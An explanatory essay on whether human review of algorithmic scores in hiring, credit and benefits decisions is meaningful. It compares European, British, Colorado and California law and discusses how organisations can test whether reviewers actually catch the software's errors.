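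The study found that the negative effect of disclosure offset the business value that AI created. The effect was milder among employees who had been with the company longer, so Tong and colleagues suggest that companies might use AI feedback for veterans and leave novices to human managers. They also want companies to explain the technology's aims and limits so that employees worry less. The Fox School of Business' *Can AI Feedback Improve Employee Performance?* (2021) connects the loss to employees' relationship with their managers, since people who don't trust their manager and feel expendable may work less well.

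An employer that responded by keeping the AI secret would risk a far greater loss of trust when somebody found out, and its employees would be unable to question how the software had judged them. The suggestion about novices is more useful, because a new employee usually has more to learn from feedback than a veteran does and may also be more discouraged by hearing that a machine wrote it. A veteran has other evidence of her ability and can treat the feedback as a list of tips.

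The study measured performance at work, which is only part of development. An employee may follow every recommendation and improve her figures without learning to judge for herself what went wrong. The study also predates the widespread use of language models to draft appraisals. A manager can now turn a few hasty notes into a polished page about an employee's "growth areas" without thinking back over the year, and so may not notice that her work declined after he changed her shifts.

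Evidence on promotion is thinner still, partly because a company never sees how the people it passed over would have done. There is also little good evidence on volunteers who mentor teenagers, or on professional coaches, who often work without a common measure of success. Findings from job centres and schools may not apply to mentors or coaches. A mentor usually sees one young person for an hour a week and has no queue to clear, so he has less need of a score to decide who needs attention, and he may have more to lose if the score changes how he listens.

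### Starting the conversation or settling it

In the child welfare trials, scores seemed to help most when they led staff to look more closely at certain cases. Advisers can use a dropout score in the same way. Maya's first adviser treated her score as a reason to invite her in, and then learned about the night shifts, which weren't in the software's data. Weighing a fact that the score leaves out takes discernment, as with Meehl's professor and his broken leg. But an adviser usually has to ask before she learns such a fact, and the student has to trust her enough to answer.

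When a score determines a person's category, and the category determines what help she can get, the same conversation achieves much less. A counsellor may listen well and sympathise, but nothing the person says will change the result unless the counsellor is willing to override it. One way to tell the two uses apart is to check whether people with the same score leave their meetings with different plans. If they nearly always leave with the same plan, the meeting probably exists to deliver a result the software has already determined.

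Using a score only to prompt a conversation has drawbacks too. Advisers who spend time with students on the list have less time for others, including those the software missed. An adviser who has just read "80 percent" may hear everything Maya says as a sign of trouble. If the adviser begins by announcing that the system has flagged her, Maya may spend the meeting defending herself.

A college could reduce these problems by giving advisers names and recent facts, such as missed classes, without the percentage. It could also add some randomly chosen students and invite everyone in the same words, so that a student could no longer infer from the invitation that somebody expects her to fail. Advisers would spend some hours with students who were doing fine, but they would also meet a few struggling students whom the software had marked as safe.

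## When does the law treat human involvement as meaningful?

Most laws on automated advice apply only to consequential decisions. They would probably cover a college's decision to refuse Maya a place, but probably not its decision to invite her in for a talk. Colorado's new law, for example, excludes routine student support unless it materially influences a larger decision. The drafters of such laws then had to decide what difference it makes if a person took part.

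Some laws exempt an organisation from special rules if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Others apply whether or not a person was involved, and require human review as a safeguard. An employer whose managers carefully read every job application would be exempt from the rules under the first kind of law, but under the second it would still have to send notices, keep records and answer requests for review.

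### What an exit rewards

Suppose an employer uses scoring software and rejects 10,000 applicants a year, and the law exempts decisions that involve a human. The employer could handle the rejections in three ways.

| Method | Staff time per year | What a rejected applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| A manager spends ten minutes on each application | 1,667 hours | A careful reader |
| Software rejects people openly, and 200 of them ask for a half-hour review | 100 hours | A notice and, on request, a careful reader |
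| A manager spends five seconds confirming each rejection | 14 hours | Neither |

Having a person confirm the software's decisions in five seconds each costs the employer least and is worst for applicants. If regulators accept this as human involvement, the employer also avoids the notices and reviews it would owe applicants if it acknowledged that software had rejected them. This exemption therefore rewards nominal review unless regulators can tell whether a reviewer read an application or only glanced at it, and are likely to check. Applicants can't help regulators much, because an employer that claims the exemption may not have to tell them that software scored them.

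There is still a reasonable case for exempting employers from the special rules when a person makes the decision. Discrimination law already covers managers who decide for themselves, and extra paperwork adds little if they really do. A strict exemption can also improve decisions, since an employer who wants it has to pay people to review cases properly. But the case depends on how strictly regulators and courts define human involvement, and on who has to prove it.

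### Solely automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A bank can therefore either involve someone meaningfully in every loan decision or, if it can rely on contract or consent, automate the decisions and provide someone when a customer asks.

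In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection regulators warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement" to avoid Article 22. They expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The doctors in the Cigna lawsuits presumably had the authority and competence, but they can't have considered much data if they spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

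Courts have since applied this idea to companies that say a person made the decision. Uber had shut drivers out of its app for suspected fraud, and argued that employees on its risk team had made those decisions. A Dutch court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case, the appeal court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud probability scores in automated decisions about drivers. The Uber ruling matters because the company had the relevant evidence, while a driver who has lost his account cannot know whether an employee in another country studied his trips or approved the decision without reviewing them.

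In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and she wanted to know how the agency had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores, and that banks made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

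The judges were worried that the woman would otherwise have nobody to question, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had not made a decision. Their ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by adding someone who nearly always agrees with the score, but they did not settle how often that person must disagree. The Austrian rulings on AMAS, the job centre score, suggest that an organisation can still avoid Article 22, but must show how staff are meant to use the score and what else they consider.

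To contest a decision, a person needs to know how it was made. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

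In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Companies would then have less reason to add a nominal reviewer, because they could more easily justify automating the decision openly. More people would also get human review only if they asked for it after the decision.

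The EU's AI Act requires human oversight as a safeguard for high-risk systems, including most software for choosing job applicants. Under Article 14, companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

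These duties apply even if a manager reads every application, so an employer can't avoid them by falsely claiming that one did. But Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, and an overseer could understand automation bias and still accept a wrong score. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

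### Green and red candidates in Britain

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the European rule's exclusion for decisions with human involvement, but Parliament rewrote the rule in 2025. Article 22A of the UK's version of the GDPR now defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, considers that this confirms its earlier guidance. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's 2026 report on recruitment, describes the person involved as someone who can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who simply applies the system's result does not qualify.

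Most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought their software only supported decisions. They required managers to look at suitability scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose who went through to the next stage. The ICO concluded that, in practice, these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

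In one of the ICO's case studies, software rates each candidate green, amber or red, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions, although she clicked to reject each one herself.

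Two people who apply for the same job can therefore have different legal rights. The manager weighs up the green candidate's answers, so Article 22A does not cover that decision, but software has effectively rejected the red candidate.

In the ICO's case, the manager doesn't read the application because of its red label, so she won't find out if the software has misjudged the answers. This differs from the way managers skimmed weak applications before they had software, when no special law applied to them. A manager who rejects a CV after five seconds has at least reacted to something in it.

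The ICO describes recruiters setting the weight that software gives to qualities such as adaptability and resourcefulness. It does not count this as human involvement in the decision, because they do it long before anyone decides about a particular candidate. This distinction is sensible because the people who set the weights, though they may have more influence than the manager, cannot see when an unusual candidate has misunderstood a question.

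Employers can either involve somebody meaningfully in each decision about a candidate or automate openly and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. Meaningful involvement takes a lot of time. A manager who spends six minutes on each of 400 applications needs 40 hours, so the software saves her little time. The ICO acknowledges that these tools are designed to reduce human labour. An employer who can't spare the time may do better to automate openly.

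The ICO's consultation draft of its guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (31 March 2026) sets out the safeguards for open automation. People must receive information about the decision and be able to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter conditions apply where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

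Some employers openly automate rejections, and the practice may already be common. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells to recruiters, so its survey is only a rough guide. The ICO's own findings come from employers it engaged with, so they don't measure how common nominal review is nationally, but they are good evidence that an employer can sincerely describe its process as human when, for most applicants, it isn't.

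### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated advice that "materially influences" a decision in fields such as employment, lending, housing, education, insurance and public benefits. According to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's guide *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), advice meets this test if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The Act has no general exemption for tools whose output a person reviews, but it excludes those that only summarise or organise material.

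It is very hard to prove that a score influenced a manager, because even the manager may not know. In November 2026 the state's Department of Law adopted rules that put the burden of proof on the employer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes from the adopted text (Staney, 2026). An employer that reviews a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person before or during a decision is presumed to have been materially influenced by it.

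The presumption extends beyond the person who makes the final choice. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that a tool may also influence a decision by filtering, organising or narrowing the information the decision-maker considers. The law firm's example is a manager who receives several hundred applications ranked by software and mainly interviews the highest-ranked applicants.

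An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the decision-maker worked. Staney lists several kinds:

- She independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do it.
- She had the authority to carry out her own review, and the expertise.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

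The attention to time is welcome, because reviewers who have no time can't use their authority or expertise. A recruiter who clears 200 applications in a four-hour afternoon has 72 seconds for each, and the software's log will record that pace. Staney points out that employers bought these tools to help recruiters work faster, and that this speed may now count against them.

The rebuttal is less convincing as a test of influence. Green and Chen's participants read a full profile of every defendant and still gave the risk score more weight than their own judgement. The score has probably influenced the manager in Colorado's example too, however many interviews she held. Her employer can prove only that she did enough work to have reached her own view. That is a sensible requirement, but it doesn't show that the score made no difference, and an applicant harmed by the score could lose her rights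 under the Act because the manager was diligent.

Counting inconsistent decisions as evidence could also backfire. An employer might tell managers to reject a few high-scoring applicants each month to build a record of independence. This would not help low-scoring applicants whose applications nobody reads, and would be unfair to the good candidates rejected to build the record. The evidence would be more useful if employers also had to explain what the manager knew that was missing from the tool's data.

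Employers can therefore avoid coverage under Colorado's Act too, although it is often contrasted with laws that exempt human review. If an employer rebuts the presumption, the Act does not cover its use of the tool in that decision. This exception is narrower because the employer has to assemble evidence, and few employers keep any. Staney says that in 20 years in recruitment he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate.

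### A second look within 45 days

If the Act applies, a rejected applicant receives a disclosure of the tool's role within 30 days. She can ask for more information, which the employer must provide within 15 days. If she asks for a person to review the decision, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* explains that the Act requires the reviewer to have authority to approve, modify or override the decision.

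According to Staney, the adopted rules state that AI "may not assist" in this review. This is presumably because, if the original software marked an applicant down for a two-year gap, a reviewer who begins by consulting the same software will probably see the gap as a problem too. The October draft allowed summarising tools to help, and the three words Staney quotes don't show whether the adopted version still does.

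A review may come too late to help a job applicant. If the employer takes the full 30 days to send its disclosure and another 45 to complete the review, at least 75 days will have passed, and someone else may have the job. The employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules set out when a company can decline. Review is likely to help more when someone's benefits have stopped or their loan application can be reopened.

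An applicant can also ask to correct inaccurate personal data, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that this does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. She can correct a record that gives her two years' experience instead of twelve. If the tool had the correct number and still predicted that she would be a poor supervisor, she has to persuade the reviewer that the prediction is wrong.

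Enforcement may not begin when the Act takes effect. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), published on 27 November, lists the remaining steps. The attorney general must give a formal opinion on the rules, his office must file them with the secretary of state, and they become final 20 days after publication. Elon Musk's company xAI is also challenging the Act in federal court and has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an injunction. Staney dates the adoption to 19 November, which would make the deadline 17 December. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

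### California's narrower test

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions have the same compliance date, 1 January 2027, but whether they apply depends much more on human involvement, because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), another law firm's summary, a tool stays outside that definition only if a person knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses the output and any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

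On paper, California's test is close to the European guidelines. A manager who confirms red ratings after a glance has not analysed anything, so California's rules should cover those rejections. Unlike in Colorado, however, a company can decide for itself that its managers pass the test and then send no notices. Colorado's rules presume the opposite once somebody has seen the score, and the test specifically includes whether that person had enough time.

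The regulations also apply to fewer organisations than Colorado's rules, which have no size threshold and include nonprofits. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the regulations cover businesses that have annual revenue of more than about 28 million dollars, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

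In California, a covered business must tell people before it uses the technology and, if they ask, explain how it processed their information and used the result. It must also normally let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. California therefore treats human review both as a test of whether the rules apply and as one way to comply with them.

There is a large exception for hiring. National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* explains that an employer need not offer the opt-out if it uses a tool only to assess how well someone would perform at work and the tool does so without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant would still be entitled to an explanation, but not necessarily to a human appeal. This makes some sense for an accurate typing test. It is harder to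 defend for software that infers resilience from a recorded interview, because the applicant is much more likely to have something useful to tell a reviewer.

California's legislators have separately targeted employers who leave dismissals to AI alone. The effect of such a rule depends on what "alone" means. An employer could send a manager a list of 30 workers with low productivity scores and ask her to sign it. A human would then have taken part, but the workers would gain very little unless the rule also specified what she must examine.

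### One rejected applicant under five laws

Nadia applies to be a warehouse supervisor at a large company. The company's software gives her a red rating because none of her job titles includes the word "supervisor", though one of her answers says she ran a night shift of 14 people for three years. The manager either glances at the rating and rejects her, or reads the whole application, considers the night shift and decides that another candidate is stronger. The table assumes that these same events happen in each jurisdiction after its rules have taken effect.

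| Law | If the manager only glances | If the manager reads everything | What Nadia can obtain after a glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Probably a solely automated decision, allowed only under an exception | Probably outside Article 22, unless the score is still decisive | An explanation, plus human intervention where the company relies on contract or consent |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | Oversight duties apply | Oversight duties apply | The protection of those duties, but no personal right to human review under Article 14 |
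| UK, Article 22A | A solely automated decision, allowed with safeguards | Outside the rules on solely automated decisions | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result |
| Colorado | Presumed influence, which the company will struggle to rebut | Presumed influence, which it can probably rebut with evidence | A disclosure, correction of wrong data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
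| California | Covered by the rules on automated decisions | Outside those rules | Notice and an explanation, but perhaps no human appeal because of the hiring exception |

Nadia has a strong point about the night shift, and she benefits most where she can make it to someone with the power to reconsider the decision. Britain gives her the clearest route to that person. Colorado gives her firm deadlines, but the company might argue that reopening the competition would be commercially unreasonable.

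A more basic problem, wherever human involvement can exempt a decision from the law, is that the applicant doesn't know whether the manager read her application. If the company honestly but wrongly believes that its managers read everything, it may send her the same short rejection either way, and she has no reason to suspect a mistake. Records of the manager's work therefore matter even to people who never see them, because a regulator can use them to check a claim that the applicant can't.

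### Too strict for business, too weak for applicants

Business groups think Colorado has set its threshold too low. In comments submitted before the first draft of the rules, the technology trade group CCIA (2026) preferred California's standard, which applies when a system replaces human decision-making. CCIA warned that Colorado's broad wording could disrupt ordinary employment decisions and leave companies following different rules in different states.

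A company that hires in Denver and Los Angeles will indeed have to run two systems or apply the stricter one everywhere. But California's standard would also bring back the incentive for employers to add a manager who approves the tool's results without reviewing them. CCIA's argument is strongest for a company whose managers study each application and use a score as one piece of evidence. Even that company now has to document its managers' work to fall outside the Act. A small firm may find it cheaper to stop using the tool or to send everyone a notice.

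In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) also wanted a narrower presumption. He asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise was not binding and gave no examples. He also criticised the state for not publishing an estimate of the rules' cost to businesses.

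Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries raised concerns at the October public hearing about possible conflicts with existing laws and the short timetable. The complaint about time is fair, because the department adopted its rules about six weeks before the Act takes effect. An employer can't redesign its hiring process, train managers and start keeping new records in that time, which includes Christmas. The xAI lawsuit may give companies some of the delay they wanted, but they can't plan on it because it depends on a judge's ruling.

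Consumer advocates, by contrast, wanted the state to strengthen its rules. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in urging this, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the hearing.

For applicants, the weakest part of the Act is probably enforcement. Mondaq's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations On Employers* explains that employers must keep relevant records for at least three years, but only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Staney adds that companies have 60 days to fix a violation. Nadia can't sue under the Act to see the log that would show a five-second review. She can complain to the attorney general, whose office must decide whether one warehouse job is worth an investigation. It would have a stronger reason to investigate if several hundred people with red ratings complained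 about the same company, but most of them will assume somebody read their applications.

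## What makes review substantive, and how can it be tested?

Suppose an investigator obtains the log from Nadia's application and finds that the manager spent six minutes on every candidate. That would help the company in Colorado, but it wouldn't show whether the manager catches mistakes. She might read each application in full and still reject everyone with a red rating. To find out whether her review protects anyone, somebody has to look at what she does both when the software is wrong and when it is right.

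### Four conditions for a reviewer

Some reviewers cannot pass such a test. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a reviewer must meet to reduce the risk to the people affected. She needs causal power, meaning she can change the result. She needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the case, the system and her own options to see when and how to step in. She needs self-control, meaning she can choose a course of action and carry it out, which is impossible if she is exhausted or the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to do the job properly.

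Public bodies have set up oversight that failed on one of these. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS it had no power to change how the algorithm worked. In Australia, the Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and often issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff could in theory have stopped a wrong notice, but many processed them without proper review, partly because managers set targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. The intentions of these staff did not fit the job, even if none of them wished claimants harm.

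Sterz and colleagues say that moral responsibility also requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who lacks one of them is therefore a poor safeguard and cannot fairly be blamed.

Intentions can also fail when an employer gives one person two conflicting jobs. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness. If she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she has to do one of her jobs badly. Bored reviewers in badly designed jobs may also overturn results just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into what makes work satisfying, accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that more motivating work could make good intentions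 more likely.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power a reviewer needs, because it depends on the setting. That is reasonable for a definition, but it makes the definition hard for an agency to apply. An agency can learn what power a reviewer has from her job description, but it can only find out whether she knows enough, and cares enough, by watching how she handles real or realistic cases.

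### What two regulators recommend

The EDPS based its 2025 briefing on these four conditions but replaced self-control with agency, meaning that the reviewer must be able to override the system when appropriate. Agency in this sense is almost the same as causal power, so the list no longer covers tired or distracted reviewers, although the EDPS discusses working hours and workload elsewhere. It adds that organisations must not leave individual reviewers to meet the conditions by themselves.

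The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns this advice into items that EU institutions can tick off when they assess their own arrangements. The items include a maximum workload for each shift, authority to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal, and a new review of the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes. The EDPS did not design the checklist as a formal test of compliance.

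*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consists largely of questions, such as whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm and whether they have information that it lacks. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the regulator published its final guidelines in July 2025, after the consultation.

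The Dutch examples resemble Meehl's broken-leg case and show what a human reviewer is there to notice. An algorithm may flag an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address, or misread an amount with a misplaced comma as an enormous and possibly fraudulent sum. A manager may see at once that an alert about an underperforming employee concerns the wrong person, but have no idea how to correct the system because nobody showed her. The items on the EDPS checklist are easier to audit, but an institution could tick most of them while its reviewers missed every protected address. Neither regulator reports a trial of its recommendations in an office that decides about people, so an organisation that adopts them still has to find out whether they work.

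### A thousand refusals

Suppose that a benefits office's software recommends refusing 1,000 claims and that 100 of those refusals would be wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 wrong refusals. She also overturns 18 of the 900 correct ones, or 2 percent, because something in the file misleads her. Her 48 overrides leave 88 errors, made up of the 70 wrongful refusals she missed and the 18 claims she should not have granted. That is only 12 fewer than the 100 errors there would have been without her.

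If she overturns 5 percent of the correct refusals instead, she creates 45 new errors while correcting the same 30. The total rises to 115, and the office would have made fewer mistakes without her. Her review breaks even when the errors she creates equal the errors she corrects:

highest tolerable rate of mistaken overrides = catch rate × (wrong refusals / right refusals)

Here that is 0.30 × (100 / 900), or about 3.3 percent. A more accurate tool makes the reviewer's job harder. If only 10 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, she would correct three of them. Three mistaken overrides among the 990 correct refusals, or about 0.3 percent, would then cancel out her corrections.

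The formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but the managers of an office may not see them that way. If they consider wrongly refusing a family three times as bad as wrongly paying one, the reviewer can overturn up to 10 percent of the correct refusals before her review does more harm than good. Managers should decide how to weight the two errors before they see the results, because afterwards they can choose whichever weight makes the review look worthwhile.

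The override rate reveals none of this. Three reviewers could each make 48 overrides on the same 1,000 files.

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overturns a correct refusal | 48 | 0 | 52 |
| The reviewer above | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| Overturns files at random | 5 | 43 | 138 |

The Dutch regulator treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation, which seems right. A rate of zero is informative if the office already knows that the tool is often wrong, because reviewers then can't be correcting its errors. If managers set a target for overrides, staff will meet it, possibly by overriding files picked at random.

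The share of overrides that were right is more useful. If the two kinds of error matter equally, review helps when more than half of the overrides are right and does harm when fewer than half are. In the table, the reviewer who catches 30 percent is right in 30 of her 48 overrides.

The EDPS thinks that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until it is fixed, but it doesn't define "frequent". Here, a perfect reviewer would have to intervene in one refusal out of ten, which seems frequent enough when the claimants may depend on the money for food.

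### Deciding before the advice appears

One remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues think this may help her judge the advice better, and the EDPS cites radiology research in support of delaying the recommendation. Ghanem (2026) argues similarly in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that, in software security, a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

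This design also gives managers data they can't get otherwise. Because it records the reviewer's first answers, they can count how often she switches to the tool's answer when it is right and how often she keeps her own when the tool is wrong, the two rates on which Beth and Anna differed.

A reviewer who must answer before seeing the tool's advice has to do the whole job herself, so the tool saves her no time. Hiding the advice may also remove its main benefit. In *Better Together?*, the tool seems to have helped by prompting workers to read more of the file, and a score that appears at the end can't do that. The reviewer may also defend her first answer out of pride, or type "refuse" every time because most of the claims she sees deserve refusal.

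An office could compromise by hiding the advice in a random tenth of cases. The Dutch regulator similarly suggests occasionally giving reviewers a decision to make entirely without the algorithm. This would reveal deskilling early, but it would do little for claimants in the other nine-tenths of cases.

Cognitive forcing refers to features that make people think before they accept an answer. Milder versions make the reviewer wait, answer a control question, or ask for the advice before it appears. In research described by Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case for some time before deciding seemed to counter part of the recommendation's influence, but they accepted the system less readily. This matters because staff who resent a feature find ways around it. During a compulsory 60-second delay, a reviewer may read carefully or be on the phone, and the log will look the same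 in both cases.

The Dutch regulator also proposes varying what reviewers see. A screen might show separate risks of theft, burglary and vandalism instead of one general score, or mix randomly chosen people with those the algorithm flagged, so that reviewers can't assume everyone on the list deserves suspicion. But the regulator warns that changing the presentation can change the decision, so two people with the same record could get different results because of a screen layout. Adding random people is harmless if the reviewer only reads their files, but harder to justify if the reviewer then calls their employers.

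### Explanations and confidence scores

Evidence is mixed on whether telling reviewers why the software reached its answer improves their review. Kasneci and Kasneci, citing Buçinca and colleagues (2021) among others, write that explanations do not reliably correct people's reliance on a system. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easy-to-read explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse treatments.

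The EDPS also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose results suggest that good explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can increase it. These results may be compatible, because an explanation can be easy to read without being easy to check. "Income weighed heavily in this refusal" sounds sensible but gives the reviewer nothing specific to check. If the explanation is "No payslip for March", she can look in the file, where she may find the March payslip behind the one for April. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact passages that support a conclusion and keeping them apart from the software's inferences. This would give reviewers more explanations they can check, though it won't help when the file lacks a relevant fact.

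A system can also show a confidence estimate for each decision. Suppose it gives 800 of the 1,000 refusals a confidence of 95 percent, and 40 of these are wrong. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 70 percent, and 60 of these are wrong. A reviewer who spends all her time on the 200 less certain cases has five times as long for each and could find up to 60 errors. She would miss all 40 errors in the other group, and the 40 claimants wrongly refused there would be worse off than if the system had shown no confidence estimates.

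Confidence scores also have to be accurate. According to Kasneci and Kasneci, badly calibrated scores lead people to rely on a system less appropriately, and people have trouble detecting the miscalibration. Sterz and colleagues find the benefits of confidence scores inconsistent. An office can at least check the scores by auditing a sample of the "95 percent" cases to see whether about one in twenty is wrong.

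Conformal prediction, a more formal method, gives the reviewer a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. A housing office might use it to sort applicants into five priority bands. If the software offers only band 2, the decision goes ahead automatically. If it offers bands 2 and 3, a person chooses between them. Sterz and colleagues report that, for certain tasks, people restricted in this way made more accurate decisions. But the guarantee holds on average, and it may fail for a woman who belongs in band 1 because of a violent partner whom no record mentions. Even a reviewer who knew about the partner could not place her in band 1 if the software offered only bands 2 and 3.

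The EDPS checklist includes a process for escalating disagreements between a reviewer and a high-confidence system output, to senior managers if necessary. This could protect claimants from decisions based on a reviewer's hunch, but reviewers could also learn to agree whenever the confidence score is high, because agreeing requires no escalation.

### Reasons for agreeing

Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention, but that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a wrong result stand because she doesn't know how to justify changing it. The Dutch regulator illustrates this difficulty with an algorithm that rates a job applicant's leadership at 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer thinks the applicant lacks leadership, but "he seemed hesitant" sounds like a weak reason to reject the score.

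One answer is to require reviewers to give reasons even when they agree with a result. The Dutch regulator wants them to be able to justify accepting a result as well as rejecting it, and Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a justification field that the reviewer fills in herself. The objection is that this takes time. A reviewer who handles 300 cases a day and spends one minute on each justification would spend five hours a day writing.

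An office could instead pick one case in ten at random, before the reviewer decides, and ask her for reasons whether she agrees with the tool or overrides it. She would write 30 short notes a day, and an override would take her no more work than an agreement. The office would lose the explanations for most overrides, which it needs to learn what the tool keeps missing, so it might also let staff tick a box marked "the record is wrong" or "a fact is missing" when they disagree.

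Written reasons are easy to fake. Staff can paste the same sentence into every file, and a language model can now write a different one for each. A manager could take 20 justifications, remove the names, and ask a colleague to match them to the files. If the colleague can't, the justifications contain little about the people concerned. Even when a reason is specific, the reviewer may have decided first and found it afterwards, and reading the justification won't reveal this.

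### A second pair of eyes

The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal or otherwise serious effects. Reviewers can work in sequence, with the second confirming or challenging the first, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other decided. Working in sequence takes less time if the second reviewer only skims, but she may anchor on both the software's output and her colleague's decision. The senior police officers in Adams and colleagues' experiment worked in sequence. They rated AI-assisted reports less accurate than other reports but approved them as often.

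Parallel review is better in principle, but its value depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The table uses two hypothetical reviewers who each catch 30 percent of the wrong refusals and overturn 2 percent of the right ones, and whose mistakes are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals corrected (of 100) | Right refusals overturned (of 900) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 18 | 88 |
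| Two, and either can overturn | 51 | 36 | 85 |
| Two, and both must agree to overturn | 9 | 0 | 91 |
| Two, and a third settles disagreements | 44 | 6 | 62 |

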